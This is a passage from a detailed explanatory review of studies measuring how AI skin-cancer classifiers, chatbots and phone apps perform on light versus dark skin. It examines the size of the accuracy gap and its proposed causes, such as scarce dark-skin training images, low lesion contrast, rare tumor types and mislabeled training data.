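| HAM 10000 | 2% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| Three dermatologists, majority vote | 84% | 40% | 40% | 21% |

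DeepDerm flagged 69 percent of cancers on light skin, but it also flagged 62 percent of harmless lesions there, so its sensitivity reflects a tendency to call lesions suspicious more than an ability to recognize cancer. On dark skin it flagged fewer lesions of both kinds, including only 23 percent of cancers, a smaller share than of harmless lesions. Much of the gap in sensitivity therefore arose because the program gave lower scores to dark-skin lesions of every kind while using the same threshold for all patients. A developer can correct a shift in scores by lowering the threshold, which is easier than correcting a failure to tell cancers from moles. But a lower threshold would have helped ModelDerm and DeepDerm very little on dark skin, where their scores barely separated cancers from harmless lesions.

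The study did not emphasize types III and IV, but its overall figures allow a rough estimate for them. DeepDerm caught about 62 percent of the cancers in that group and ModelDerm about 49 percent. Both results are much closer to those for light skin than to those for types V and VI, and ModelDerm did better than it did on light skin. In this study, at least, the loss of sensitivity was concentrated in types V and VI.

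### Rare cancers in the dark-skin group

The matching left the two groups with similar numbers of cancers but different types. In the light-skin group, 42 of the 49 cancers were basal cell carcinomas, squamous cell carcinomas or melanomas. In the dark-skin group, only 16 of the 48 were. The other 32 were diseases that Daneshjou and colleagues classed as uncommon, a category that includes Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer of the cells lining blood vessels, and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that appears in the skin. The comparison between light and dark skin is therefore also a comparison between common and uncommon cancers, and few of the uncommon ones would have been in the classifiers' training images.

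The team repeated the analysis with the rare diseases removed.

| Reader | AUROC, types I–II | AUROC, types V–VI | Sensitivity, types I–II | Sensitivity, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.68 | 0.70 | 45% | 25% |
| DeepDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 71% | 31% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 2% | 6% |
| Three dermatologists | 0.80 | 0.81 | 93% | 62% |

With rare cancers excluded, ModelDerm's AUROC gap disappeared. This may be because its developers had used a wider range of skin tones than the other two systems' developers, but the evidence is one classifier and 16 cancers on dark skin. ModelDerm still caught a smaller share of cancers on dark skin (4 of 16) than on light skin (19 of 42), though chance could easily account for that. Most of the AUROC gap remained for DeepDerm and HAM 10000. DeepDerm caught about 5 of the 16 common cancers on dark skin and 30 of the 42 on light skin, a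 difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Rare cancers therefore explain part of the gap in the headline figures, but not all of it, at least for DeepDerm.

### The dermatologists' own errors

The dermatologists who read the photographs also missed a larger share of cancers on dark skin. The preprint's main text gives their sensitivity as 72 percent on light skin and 59 percent on dark skin, but a supplementary table gives 84 and 40 percent. The table's figures are probably right, because only they fit the very small p-value in the text. Like the classifiers, the dermatologists also flagged fewer harmless lesions on dark skin. When the team left out the rare diseases, the dermatologists' AUROC was about 0.8 in both groups, but their sensitivity was still 93 percent on light skin and 62 percent on dark skin.

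The three readers had only photographs. Daneshjou and colleagues were concerned with the labels that developers use, and say they are not making a claim about how dermatologists perform in general. Many training collections take their labels from dermatologists who looked at a picture and never saw a biopsy result. Errors in such labels, called label noise, were more common for dark skin in this study.

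Suppose a developer has pictures of 50 cancers on dark skin and asks dermatologists to label them from the photographs. If the dermatologists catch 40 percent, they will label 20 pictures "malignant" and 30 "benign." A network trained on these pictures learns to classify lesions like the 30 missed cancers as benign. If the developer then tests the network against labels made in the same way, it will be counted as correct each time it repeats the mistake. Its true sensitivity would be 40 percent, but its measured sensitivity could be 100 percent. A performance gap can stay hidden in this way even when the developer has plenty of dark-skin images and reports results for them separately. Hekler and colleagues found that a melanoma classifier did significantly worse after training on dermatologists' labels than after training on biopsy results.

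### Fine-tuning on the Stanford images

The team next asked whether more training could remove the gap. They could not alter ModelDerm, which they could reach only through its website, but they fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 by continuing to train them on 60 percent of the images in the new collection. They used another 20 percent to decide when to stop and the remaining 20 percent as a test. They repeated this 20 times with different random splits and averaged the results.

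| Classifier | Types I–II, before | Types V–VI, before | Types I–II, after | Types V–VI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The gap closed, and both classifiers outperformed the three dermatologists on dark skin, where the dermatologists' AUROC was 0.62. This is good evidence that dark skin does not inherently prevent a neural network from detecting cancer. It is weaker evidence that a few hundred extra images would fix a commercial product. The test images came from the same clinics, the same kinds of phone and the same mix of diseases as the fine-tuning images, so the classifiers may have learned what Stanford's biopsied lesions look like more than what cancer looks like on dark skin. Each test split held only about ten dark-skin cancers. Averaging over 20 splits reduces the effect of which images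 land in each test set, but every split draws on the same 48 cancers. An AUROC of 0.77 is also well below the 0.92 that HAM 10000 achieved on its own test images.

The team also tried three training methods meant to make a classifier work equally well across groups of images, without adding new images. None narrowed DeepDerm's gap, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.63 on light skin and 0.45 to 0.50 on dark skin. However, the methods could balance the groups only by image source, not by skin tone.

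### What biopsied lesions leave out

Every lesion in the Stanford collection had worried a doctor enough to be cut out or sampled. This selection affects the harmless lesions most. Doctors rarely biopsy an obviously ordinary mole, so the harmless lesions in the collection are the doubtful cases, and a classifier will raise more false alarms on them than on the moles of pharmacy customers.

The selection also leaves out cancers that no doctor suspected, such as an unnoticed melanoma on the sole of the foot, because they would never have entered Stanford's biopsy records. If doctors overlook more cancers on dark skin, the collection is missing some of the hardest cases in that group, and the true gap could be wider than the measured one. Nobody can check this from the collection itself. Researchers also can't use it to measure performance on acral melanoma, because the released data do not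 include where on the body each lesion was.

The three classifiers are also old. Esteva and colleagues published the design behind DeepDerm in 2017, and the Stanford team collected ModelDerm's answers in December 2020. Their poor results don't show how well a system built in 2026 would do.

### Later classifiers on the same photographs

Researchers have since used the Stanford images to test newer networks, and the pattern is much less clear. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) froze four networks and trained only a simple final step on part of the Stanford collection to separate cancers from harmless lesions. One network had learned from dermoscopic images of skin tumors, two from dermatology pictures paired with text, and one from everyday photographs. The researchers measured each network's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity,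 in the three skin-type groups and subtracted the worst group's figure from the best's.

The gaps ranged from 0.10 to 0.18. The network trained on skin tumors did worst on the lightest skin, and the one trained on everyday photographs did worst on the darkest. Kunwor and colleagues concluded that the effect of skin tone is small and has no consistent direction, but warned that the test had only 55 to 77 images per group. They measured each gap as the best group's result minus the worst group's, which can never be negative. By a rough calculation, three groups of that size would differ by about 0.1 through chance alone, even if a network worked equally well on all of them. The results are therefore compatible with no real gap or with a moderate one that the test was too small to detect.

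Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, trained a more recent type of network on the real Stanford images before trying artificial ones. It classified 83.3 percent of lesions correctly on light skin, 74.6 percent on medium skin and 89.7 percent on dark skin. Accuracy was highest on dark skin, but overall accuracy is a poor guide to cancer detection when most lesions are harmless. A program that labeled every lesion in the collection harmless would miss every cancer and still be right about 76, 69 and 77 percent of the time in the three groups. The low figure for medium skin probably reflects its higher share of cancers. Each test included only 41 dark-skin images, of which about ten would have been cancers.

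Both teams trained on images from the collection they tested on, nearly a third of which show dark skin. Their results therefore fit with the fine-tuning experiment, since a classifier has no consistent disadvantage on dark skin after training on a balanced set from the same clinics. They do not show how a classifier performs on patients unlike those it was trained on, which the original Stanford test measured.

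### The pooled estimate and its problems

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a December 2025 meta-analysis by Tjiu and Lu, provides the only estimate that combines results from several studies. It covers 18 studies and more than 70,000 test images. For the six studies that gave results by skin tone, the combined AUROC was 0.89 for lighter skin (types I to III) and 0.82 for darker skin (types IV to VI). If both figures are right, a classifier comparing one cancer with one harmless lesion ranks the harmless one higher in about 11 of every 100 pairs on lighter skin and 18 of every 100 on darker skin.

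A gap of that size is believable, but there are good reasons not to rely on the estimate. Tjiu and Lu used recorded skin types where they could, then descriptions such as "Asian" or "dark skin," and then the country a study came from. They treated Taiwanese patients as types III to IV, a range that spans both of their groups. They write that they pooled only studies with verifiable results for each group, but in their summary they mark the skin-tone information in two of the six studies as a proxy.

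The review lists the Stanford study as having 1,850 images and an AUROC of 0.90, but it had 656 images and AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.67. If a figure like 0.90 went into the pooled result, it would have raised the average and could have hidden much of the gap. One table lists another of the six studies as reporting only accuracy, but the skin-tone comparison includes AUROCs for it. Most of the studies in the review compared software with human experts, so any cancers the experts missed on dark skin may have counted as correct answers for the software. The estimate of 0.07 could be too high or too low, and its p-value, below 0.01, does not account for these errors.

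A narrative review by Dowie (2025), *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, also concludes that accuracy is lower on darker skin in most studies. However, only two of its eight studies compare cancer detection on light and dark skin, and both used the Stanford photographs. Another study is about outlining lesions, and two by Aggarwal are about telling melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, so every image showed a cancer. Kamulegeya and colleagues tested an app called Skin Image Search in Uganda and found that it diagnosed 17 percent of skin conditions correctly on type VI skin. They compared this with 69.9 percent, a figure reported from the app's training, which was mostly on lighter skin. Schneider and colleagues, by contrast, found a system 86.5 percent accurate on types IV to VI, but only about 11 percent of its 163 images showed cancers.

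In *Closing the AI generalisation gap*, Rikhye and colleagues (2025) at Google used private data and found that errors by their system and by dermatologists were associated with several categories of skin condition but not with demographic factors. The system covers skin complaints in general, most of which are not cancer, so the result is more relevant to the causes of error than to the size of the gap in cancer detection.

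### Chatbots and phone apps

Most people who want a picture of a mole assessed probably don't have access to a research classifier and are more likely to use a general chatbot or an app. Researchers have tested chatbots and apps on different skin tones, mostly with small sets of images.

In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) gave the chatbot 324 of the Stanford images, showing six kinds of lesion, and asked it to list three possible diagnoses and say whether the lesion was malignant. For melanomas, its first diagnosis was right in 100 percent of cases on skin types I and II, 29 percent on types III and IV, and 43 percent on types V and VI. They called the loss of sensitivity statistically significant.

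The margins of error and test statistics show that the percentages come from very few melanomas. The chatbot named all 5 in the lightest group, 2 of 7 in the middle group and 3 of 7 in the darkest. An exact test, which suits numbers this small better than the study's test, gives about an 8 percent chance of a difference at least that large between the lightest and darkest groups if the chatbot were equally accurate on both. The study also found no significant difference by skin type in whether the chatbot called lesions benign or malignant, which matters more for screening because a chatbot that mistakes a melanoma for another cancer may still send the patient to a doctor.

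Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, tested ChatGPT, again using GPT-4o, and three apps that cost $5 to $10 a week. They chose 102 Stanford images, 34 from each of the three skin-type groups. Half of the 102 images showed cancers.

| Result for the four applications together | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
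|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 25.0% | 22.1% | 18.4% |
| Cancers flagged (sensitivity) | 42.7% | 55.9% | 41.2% |
| Harmless lesions cleared (specificity) | 79.4% | 67.7% | 69.1% |

The share of correct diagnoses fell steadily from light to dark skin, but the differences were small. Each group had only 34 images, and all four applications assessed each one, so the 136 answers per group are less informative than 136 separate cases would be. Sensitivity was almost the same on the lightest and darkest skin and highest in between, and the variation was not statistically significant (p = 0.167). Poor overall performance was a bigger problem than the differences between skin types. The applications missed more than half the cancers and 62.5 percent of the melanomas. ChatGPT and two of the apps mistook a Kaposi sarcoma on type V or VI skin for the dark marks that inflammation leaves behind,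 and the other app mistook it for a bruise.

ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) describes a larger Northwestern Medicine study, published in the Annals of Internal Medicine on December 1, 2026, in which researchers tested ten apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients. None met the accuracy benchmarks for both spotting suspicious lesions and ruling out harmless ones, and one app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas. The article supports the general finding that consumer apps are unreliable, but it gives no results by skin tone, so it doesn't show whether they are less reliable for some people than for others.

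### Two tests of GPT-5.2 that disagree

Two studies from 2026 used a more recent model, GPT-5.2, and came to opposite conclusions about skin tone.

*Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 656 Stanford images in February and March 2026. The researchers asked each model for its three most likely diagnoses and gave 3 points if the correct one came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and none if it was missing. The average scores for images of cancers were as follows:

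| Model | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |

Both models did far worse on the darkest skin, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their answers. But a model scored only if it named the exact disease or one in the same family, so answering "melanoma" for a Kaposi sarcoma would score nothing, even though the model had recognized a cancer. Two thirds of the dark-skin cancers in this collection are rare. The researchers did not separate rare cancers from common ones, so their figures can't show how much of the drop in performance comes from skin tone.

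Gemini listed at least one cancer among its three diagnoses for 81 percent of the cancers but also for 77 percent of the harmless lesions. ChatGPT did so for 67 percent of the cancers and 57.5 percent of the harmless lesions. Both models therefore did only slightly better than random guessing. Using these lists to decide on referrals would send most people with harmless lesions to a doctor.

*Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) used a different collection, MILK10k, which has a dermoscopic image and a close-up photograph of each of 5,240 lesions, with biopsy results and a skin-tone rating from 0 (darkest) to 5 (lightest). Only six lesions had the darkest rating, so the researchers merged them with the next class, then sampled 92 lesions from each of the five resulting classes. When GPT-5.2 judged whether a lesion was malignant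 from the dermoscopic image alone, it did best on darker skin.

| Skin-tone class | Cancers flagged | Harmless lesions cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (darkest) | 79% | 52% | 63% |
| 2 | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| 3 | 40% | 68% | 53% |
| 4 | 38% | 46% | 41% |
| 5 (lightest) | 48% | 64% | 55% |

Frederickson and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the classes in their main measure, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged lesions that are cancers. They interpret this as evidence of fairness, but it is better evidence that the system performs poorly. Its overall accuracy was 56 percent when half the lesions were cancers, which is close to chance and leaves little room for a gap between classes. The difference in cancers flagged between the two darker classes and the three lighter ones was still large, and it ran against the usual expectation that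 detection is worse on darker skin.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether models could name the disease from ordinary photographs, while Frederickson and colleagues tested only whether they could identify malignancy from dermoscopic images. The darkest class in MILK10k is also probably lighter than the type V and VI group at Stanford, since it includes almost no lesions on the darkest-rated skin. Neither study shows which of these differences matters most. Testing one model on the same task with both collections would help.

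### Systems that nobody has compared by skin tone

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests, so even the most recent results are for outdated products. The four phone applications that Shah and Agarwal tested are no more likely to be current.

Specialist systems have also advanced. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, describes a test of PanDerm, a large model for dermatology images, on 1,117 difficult and varied cases that 652 physicians also assessed. PanDerm separated cancers from harmless lesions with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.78 for the physicians' combined judgment. The three classifiers tested at Stanford scored only 0.56 to 0.67, although on different cases, and PanDerm's included dermoscopic images. LaGrego gives no results by skin tone, and Kunwor and colleagues list PanDerm among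 the models they have yet to test. Its high overall score could reflect a smaller gap between skin tones, because a more accurate system has fewer errors to distribute unequally, or it could reflect excellent performance on light skin and only fair performance on dark skin.

The section "What do regulators and health services require of tools already in use?" covers trials of products doctors already use, such as the DermaSensor device and the DERM triage software.

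### How large the gap is, and how certain

Older classifiers trained mostly on light skin performed much worse on skin types V and VI. DeepDerm's sensitivity was 46 percentage points lower on dark skin, though with so few cancers the true difference could be anywhere from about 30 to 65 points. For common cancers alone, the gap was 40 points (plausible range roughly 15 to 65). These are the strongest figures in favor of Adamson and Smith's claim, but they come from a classifier that performed poorly on all skin types. The three classifiers' AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, was 0.09 to 0.15 lower on dark skin across all diseases and 0 to 0.13 lower for common ones.

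It is fairly certain that systems of that kind detect cancer less well on darker skin, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and it is doubtful whether the systems of 2026 have the same gap at all. Much of the apparent agreement between studies comes from their use of the same pictures. The Stanford test, both ChatGPT-4o studies, the larger test of ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini, and the two experiments with newer networks all drew their dark-skin cancers from the same 48 images. If those images are unusual, as the number of rare cancers among them suggests, all of these studies share the problem. The main test on other images, Frederickson and colleagues' study, found no disadvantage for darker skin.

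A much larger test could show whether any given system detects cancer less well on darker skin. Suppose a classifier catches 85 percent of cancers on light skin and 75 percent on dark skin, a difference that would matter to patients. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need around 250 confirmed cancers in each group, about five times as many as the Stanford collection has on dark skin. The shortage is worse for melanoma. Housley and colleagues had seven melanomas on type V and VI skin, too few to establish whether a chatbot misses melanoma more often there than on light skin.

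## Why does accuracy fall on darker skin?

Adamson and Smith expected accuracy to fall on darker skin because training images include so little of it. Researchers have since proposed several other causes. Networks may rely on the color of the skin around a lesion, and lesions may stand out less on dark skin. Darker-skinned patients tend to have different tumors in different places, and more of their images may be mislabeled. Developers may also choose a decision threshold using images of light skin and apply it to everyone. These causes are hard to separate because images of dark skin usually differ from the rest of a collection in several ways, including the tumors, cameras and clinics. Only a few experiments have changed one factor while keeping the others fixed.

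### Too few examples of dark skin

If one image in 200 shows dark skin, a network could misclassify every image of dark skin and lose only half a percentage point of overall accuracy. Training reduces the error over the whole collection, so mistakes on dark skin have very little effect on the weights.

Groh and colleagues tested how much the skin types in the training images affect accuracy. They built a dataset, Fitzpatrick 17k, by collecting 16,577 clinical images of 114 skin conditions from two online dermatology atlases and having annotators label each with a Fitzpatrick skin type. They trained one network design three times, each time on only two neighboring skin types, and tested it on the other four. For comparison, they also trained it on a random 80 percent of all the images. The table shows how often the network named the right condition out of 114. Random guessing would be right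 0.9 percent of the time.

| Skin types in training | Training images | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 7,755 | – | – | 15.9% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| III–IV | 6,089 | 10.0% | 13.0% | – | – | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| V–VI | 2,168 | 4.4% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 12.9% | – | – |
| All | 12,751 | 15.8% | 16.9% | 22.2% | 24.1% | 28.9% | 15.5% |

Each of the first three networks did best on the skin types closest to those in its training images, and the network trained on dark skin did worst on the lightest skin. This is good evidence that networks are less accurate on skin types unlike those in their training images, and that dark skin is not simply harder to read.

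In the last row, where training included all skin types, accuracy showed no steady trend from light to dark skin. It was highest on type V, even though the collection had about half as many type V images as type I images. The number of training images can't explain this pattern alone, because some conditions are easier to recognize than others and the mix of conditions differed between skin types.

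The experiment is also limited as evidence about cancer. Nearly three quarters of the images show conditions that are not growths, such as inflammation, and only 2,263 show malignant lesions. The network trained on types V and VI had less than a third as many training images as the one trained on types I and II, which partly explains its lower scores. And 25 of the 114 conditions had no type VI examples.

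In an earlier study, *Fairness of Classifiers Across Skin Tones*, Kinyanjui and colleagues (2020) found no measurable correlation between skin tone and accuracy. They estimated skin tone with the individual typology angle in one collection of dermoscopic images and one of clinical images. However, most of the images had angles between 34.5 and 48 degrees, which correspond to lighter skin, so the study had few images of dark skin in which to find a drop in accuracy.

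The angle is also a poor measure of skin tone. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) compared four published ways of using it on the ISIC 2018 dermoscopic collection, and they disagreed widely. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, tried to sort test images by the angle but gave up because many "dark" images were dark from shadows, hair or the lesion itself. Errors like these would hide a real relationship, so the null result is weak evidence that the shortage of examples is not a cause.

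### Balanced training sets

Pope, Hassanuzzaman and colleagues (2024) reported in *Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias* that training on equal numbers of light and dark skin images did not shrink the accuracy gap, though it should have if a shortage of dark skin images were the cause. They first trained a network to separate malignant from benign lesions, using the 3,623 dermoscopic images in the ISIC archive that had both a skin type and a diagnosis. Five sixths of the images showed types I and II, which they called light. The rest showed types III and IV, which they called dark because no image was labelled type V or VI. They then discarded images until about 500 remained, half light and half dark, and trained again.

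The second network classified 50.0 percent of light-skin images and 34.2 percent of dark-skin images as malignant. Pope and colleagues describe this as better detection of malignant lesions on lighter skin, but each percentage is a share of all the test images for that skin group, including images of harmless lesions. Their detailed results differ from that description.

| Network trained on the balanced set | Types I–II | Types III–IV |
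|---|---|---|
| Test images | 76 | 79 |
| Cancers among them | 44 (58%) | 24 (30%) |
| Images called malignant | 42 (55%) | 27 (34%) |
| Cancers flagged | 32 of 44 (73%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 10 of 32 (31%) | 13 of 55 (24%) |

The detailed results list 42 light-skin images classified as malignant, but the 50.0 percent figure is based on 38. More importantly, the light-skin test images contained almost twice the proportion of cancers that the dark-skin images did, so a good classifier should have flagged a larger share of them. Pope and colleagues measured bias by dividing the share of dark-skin images flagged by the share of light-skin images flagged, and they counted any result below 0.80 as biased. Their network scored 0.68. A perfect classifier, which flagged every cancer and nothing else, would have scored 0.52 on the same images and looked more biased.

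For missed cancers, the relevant comparison is sensitivity of 73 percent against 58 percent. A difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the network worked equally well on both groups. Before balancing, sensitivity was 65 percent on light skin and 56 percent on dark skin, and the test included only 27 cancers on dark skin. These samples are too small to show whether balancing helped, hurt or did nothing.

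The study is also a weaker test of the simple account because the team balanced the data by discarding images, which cut the dark-skin images from 604 to about 250. Dark skin made up a larger share of the training set, but the network had fewer examples of it to learn from. If the number of examples matters more than their share, there is no reason to expect this kind of balancing to close a gap.

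In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* (2021), Aggarwal also found a performance gap between networks trained on equal numbers of images. Aggarwal trained one network on 150 images of skin types I to III and another on 150 images of types IV and V to tell melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, then tested each on 30 new images of the skin types it had trained on. The light-skin network recognized 60 percent of melanomas and the dark-skin network 53 percent. Aggarwal suggested that skin disease may vary more in appearance on darker skin, so a network would need more dark-skin images than light-skin ones to do equally well.

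That idea is plausible, and if true, even a perfectly balanced collection could leave a gap. But the 60 and 53 percent are 9 and 8 melanomas out of 15, a difference of one image. Both networks were also close to guessing, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60, and neither had to recognize a harmless lesion.

### The skin around the lesion

A network may use any feature of a picture that helped it during training, even one unrelated to the disease. For example, doctors often place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so a network can learn to associate rulers with cancer. Skin color could work the same way. If most of the melanomas in a collection come from very pale patients, the network will treat pale skin as a sign of melanoma and give lower scores to melanomas on dark skin.

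Networks can learn from the background of an image. Attia and Mukherjee cite work by Bissoto and colleagues, whose classifier beat a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance even after training on images with the lesion erased. Attia and Mukherjee also mapped how much each part of an image contributed to their own network's prediction. In 52 percent of 3,000 training images, more than 40 percent of the influence lay near the image's border. In the nine images that Esteva and colleagues mapped, however, the lesions mattered far more than the skin.

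Researchers have digitally darkened pictures to test whether skin color itself changes a model's answer. Mohamed Akrout, a computer engineer at the University of Tennessee, describes two such experiments in an article that Columbia Gorge News republished in 2026. In one, he and his colleagues trained a model on pictures of light-skinned patients and found that its accuracy dropped sharply when they darkened the skin in the pictures. A caption in Fast Company Middle East's copy of the article, *Skin cancer detection tools powered by AI are improving*, adds that the pictures showed moles. Akrout gives no figures, number of images or reference to a published paper for this experiment, so it is weak evidence.

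The other experiment tested two chatbots, including GPT-4, using 20 prompts on three images each, and was first reported in *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cirone, Akrout and colleagues, 2024). When the team darkened a picture of a benign mole, both chatbots called it a melanoma. Akrout's article says that the team darkened only the skin around the mole, but the original paper refers to darkened "pigment" and a "darkened lesion." A darker mole is more suspicious, so if the mole itself was darkened, the chatbots may not have been reacting to the skin at all. With so few images, the experiment shows at most that a change in color can flip a chatbot's answer. The error was also a false alarm, whereas the Stanford classifiers mostly missed cancers on dark skin.

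In *Investigating the Performance of VisualDx on Common Dermatologic Conditions*, Cirone, Akrout and colleagues (2024) ran a larger darkening experiment on VisualDx, a commercial program that helps doctors name skin conditions. For each of 16 conditions, they collected ten pictures on skin types I to III and ten on types IV to VI. They then made a third set by editing the light-skin pictures to look like darker skin. The table shows how often VisualDx ranked the correct condition first, calculated from the results for each condition.

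| | Real light skin (I–III) | Real dark skin (IV–VI) | Light skin, digitally darkened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 conditions | 112 of 160 (70%) | 113 of 160 (71%) | 76 of 160 (48%) |
| Melanoma and the two carcinomas | 15 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The program lost a third of its correct answers when the pictures were digitally darkened, but its overall accuracy was no lower on real dark skin. Cirone and colleagues report better results on light skin for all but three conditions, but their figures for the program's first choice show higher accuracy on light skin for five conditions, higher accuracy on dark skin for five, and equal accuracy for six. The editing changed the whole picture, including the lesion, and so probably produced colors that no real patient has. Digital darkening can therefore exaggerate how badly a program does on real dark skin. VisualDx also received each patient's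 skin type and a description of the lesion along with the picture.

Attia and Mukherjee tested the effect of background skin tone by training a network to ignore it. They used their maps to locate each lesion, kept it unchanged, and replaced the surrounding skin with artificial skin in tones from type I to type VI. After this training, changing only the background tone barely affected the network's melanoma decisions. If background color had caused most of the errors on dark skin, the retrained network should have done much better on it. The original network was 84.8 percent accurate on 342 held-out images from HAM10000, the mostly light-skinned collection it had trained on, and 64 percent accurate on 100 ISIC images of darker skin. The retrained network scored 66 percent on the same 100 images. A test on 100 images could miss a modest improvement, but it would have shown the recovery of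 most of a 21-point loss. The background influenced this network, but something else caused most of the drop in accuracy.

### Contrast between lesion and skin

A brown mole may be harder to see on brown skin. Dowie describes a 2024 study in which Benčević and colleagues tested this indirectly, through segmentation, or drawing a lesion's outline. They compared computer-drawn outlines with reference outlines on three collections of 200, 191 and 1,300 images, using the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). The higher the estimated chance that the skin was type V or VI, the worse the outlines were. They suggested that low contrast was the reason.

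The skin types in that study were estimates, and one of the collections, PH2, contains only patients with type II or III skin. Any link in PH2 between outlines and "type V or VI" must therefore come from something else that makes an image dark, such as lighting. *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) notes that the color a camera records mixes skin tone with lighting and camera settings. In addition, a poor outline harms only systems that crop or measure the lesion before classifying it. Esteva and colleagues' network, like many others, used the whole picture.

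Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DDI-CoCo*, measured the contrast between lesions and nearby skin and linked it to cancer detection. For each Stanford photograph, they sampled the color at three points on the lesion and three on healthy skin nearby, then calculated a contrast score with the formula web designers use to check whether text is legible. They split the images into high and low contrast at the median. They trained three networks on 25,331 ISIC images and tested them on the Stanford photographs. All three did better on high-contrast images. The performance gap between light and dark skin was large among low-contrast images and almost absent among high-contrast ones.

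Low contrast between lesion and skin was about equally common on dark and light skin in the Stanford images, so it can't by itself explain the lower accuracy on dark skin there. By Chiu and colleagues' measure, 111 of 203 dark-skin images had low contrast, against 114 of 202 light-skin images. But low contrast reduced accuracy more on dark skin. The networks may have learned to handle faint lesions on light skin from thousands of examples but had almost none on dark skin. The contrast problem would then be partly a result of the shortage of dark-skin training images. As this explanation predicts, when Chiu and colleagues trained the networks further on most of the Stanford images, the accuracy gap between low- and high-contrast images disappeared, and so did the disadvantage on dark skin.

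Two features of the study make its result uncertain. The contrast score is a ratio of brightnesses, so a small difference between two dark colors can score as highly as a large difference between two light ones, although the small difference may be harder for a network to use. Chiu and colleagues also kept the rare cancers that make up two thirds of the collection's dark-skin cancers. If most of these were in the low-contrast half, the type of cancer rather than the contrast could explain the result.

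### Tumor types and body sites

A classifier trained on few examples of a kind of tumor will probably misjudge it on any skin. Acral melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas make up a larger share of skin cancers in Black patients, and both are scarce in the training images, so a classifier could be less accurate for these patients even if skin color itself had no effect. The same cancer can also look different on darker skin. According to Cirone and colleagues' study of VisualDx, more than half of basal cell carcinomas in patients of color are pigmented and look pearly brown or black, while textbooks usually show a pink nodule. A network that has learned to associate this cancer with pink may misclassify a brown one as a mole.

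The Stanford results partly support this explanation. After the team removed rare cancers, the gap narrowed for one classifier but persisted for another. Google's researchers also found that their system's errors were associated with categories of skin condition rather than demographic factors.

Attia and Mukherjee's test adds some evidence. They measured how closely each of their 100 dark-skin images resembled the training images by comparing the patterns the images produced inside the network. By that measure, 37 were unlike anything in the training set. Their original network was right on 81 percent of the other 63, close to its usual accuracy. By subtraction, it was right on only 13 of the 37, which is worse than guessing.

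The measure can't separate unfamiliar skin from unfamiliar lesions, and Attia and Mukherjee note that their training set was short of both dark skin and advanced, raised lesions. Another of their networks trained on the same 774 melanomas and on eight times as many harmless lesions, from the same mostly light-skinned collection, and scored about 82 percent on the 100 dark-skin images. The wider range of lesions, with little extra dark skin, seems to have recovered most of the lost accuracy. A change in the overall level of the network's scores could also have produced this result. The 100 images may not show very dark skin either, since Pope and colleagues found no type V or VI labels in the ISIC archive in 2024.

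Differences in tumor stage can also hide an accuracy gap. VisualDx named melanoma first in eight of ten pictures on darker skin and six of ten on lighter skin. Cirone and colleagues attribute the difference to the melanomas on darker skin being more advanced and so easier to recognize. A program can do well on such pictures and still miss melanomas at the early stage, when finding them would help patients most.

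### Wrong labels from visual diagnosis

When dermatologists label skin lesions from photographs, a network trained on those labels can learn their mistakes, which were more common on dark skin in the Stanford test. Hekler and colleagues showed that such labels harm a melanoma classifier, but did not show that the harm is greater on dark skin.

Wrong labels probably explain little of the accuracy gap measured so far. When fewer than one image in a hundred in a dataset shows dark skin, there are few dark-skin labels to get wrong. Wrong labels should become a bigger problem as developers add dark-skin images, especially if they label them by eye to save time.

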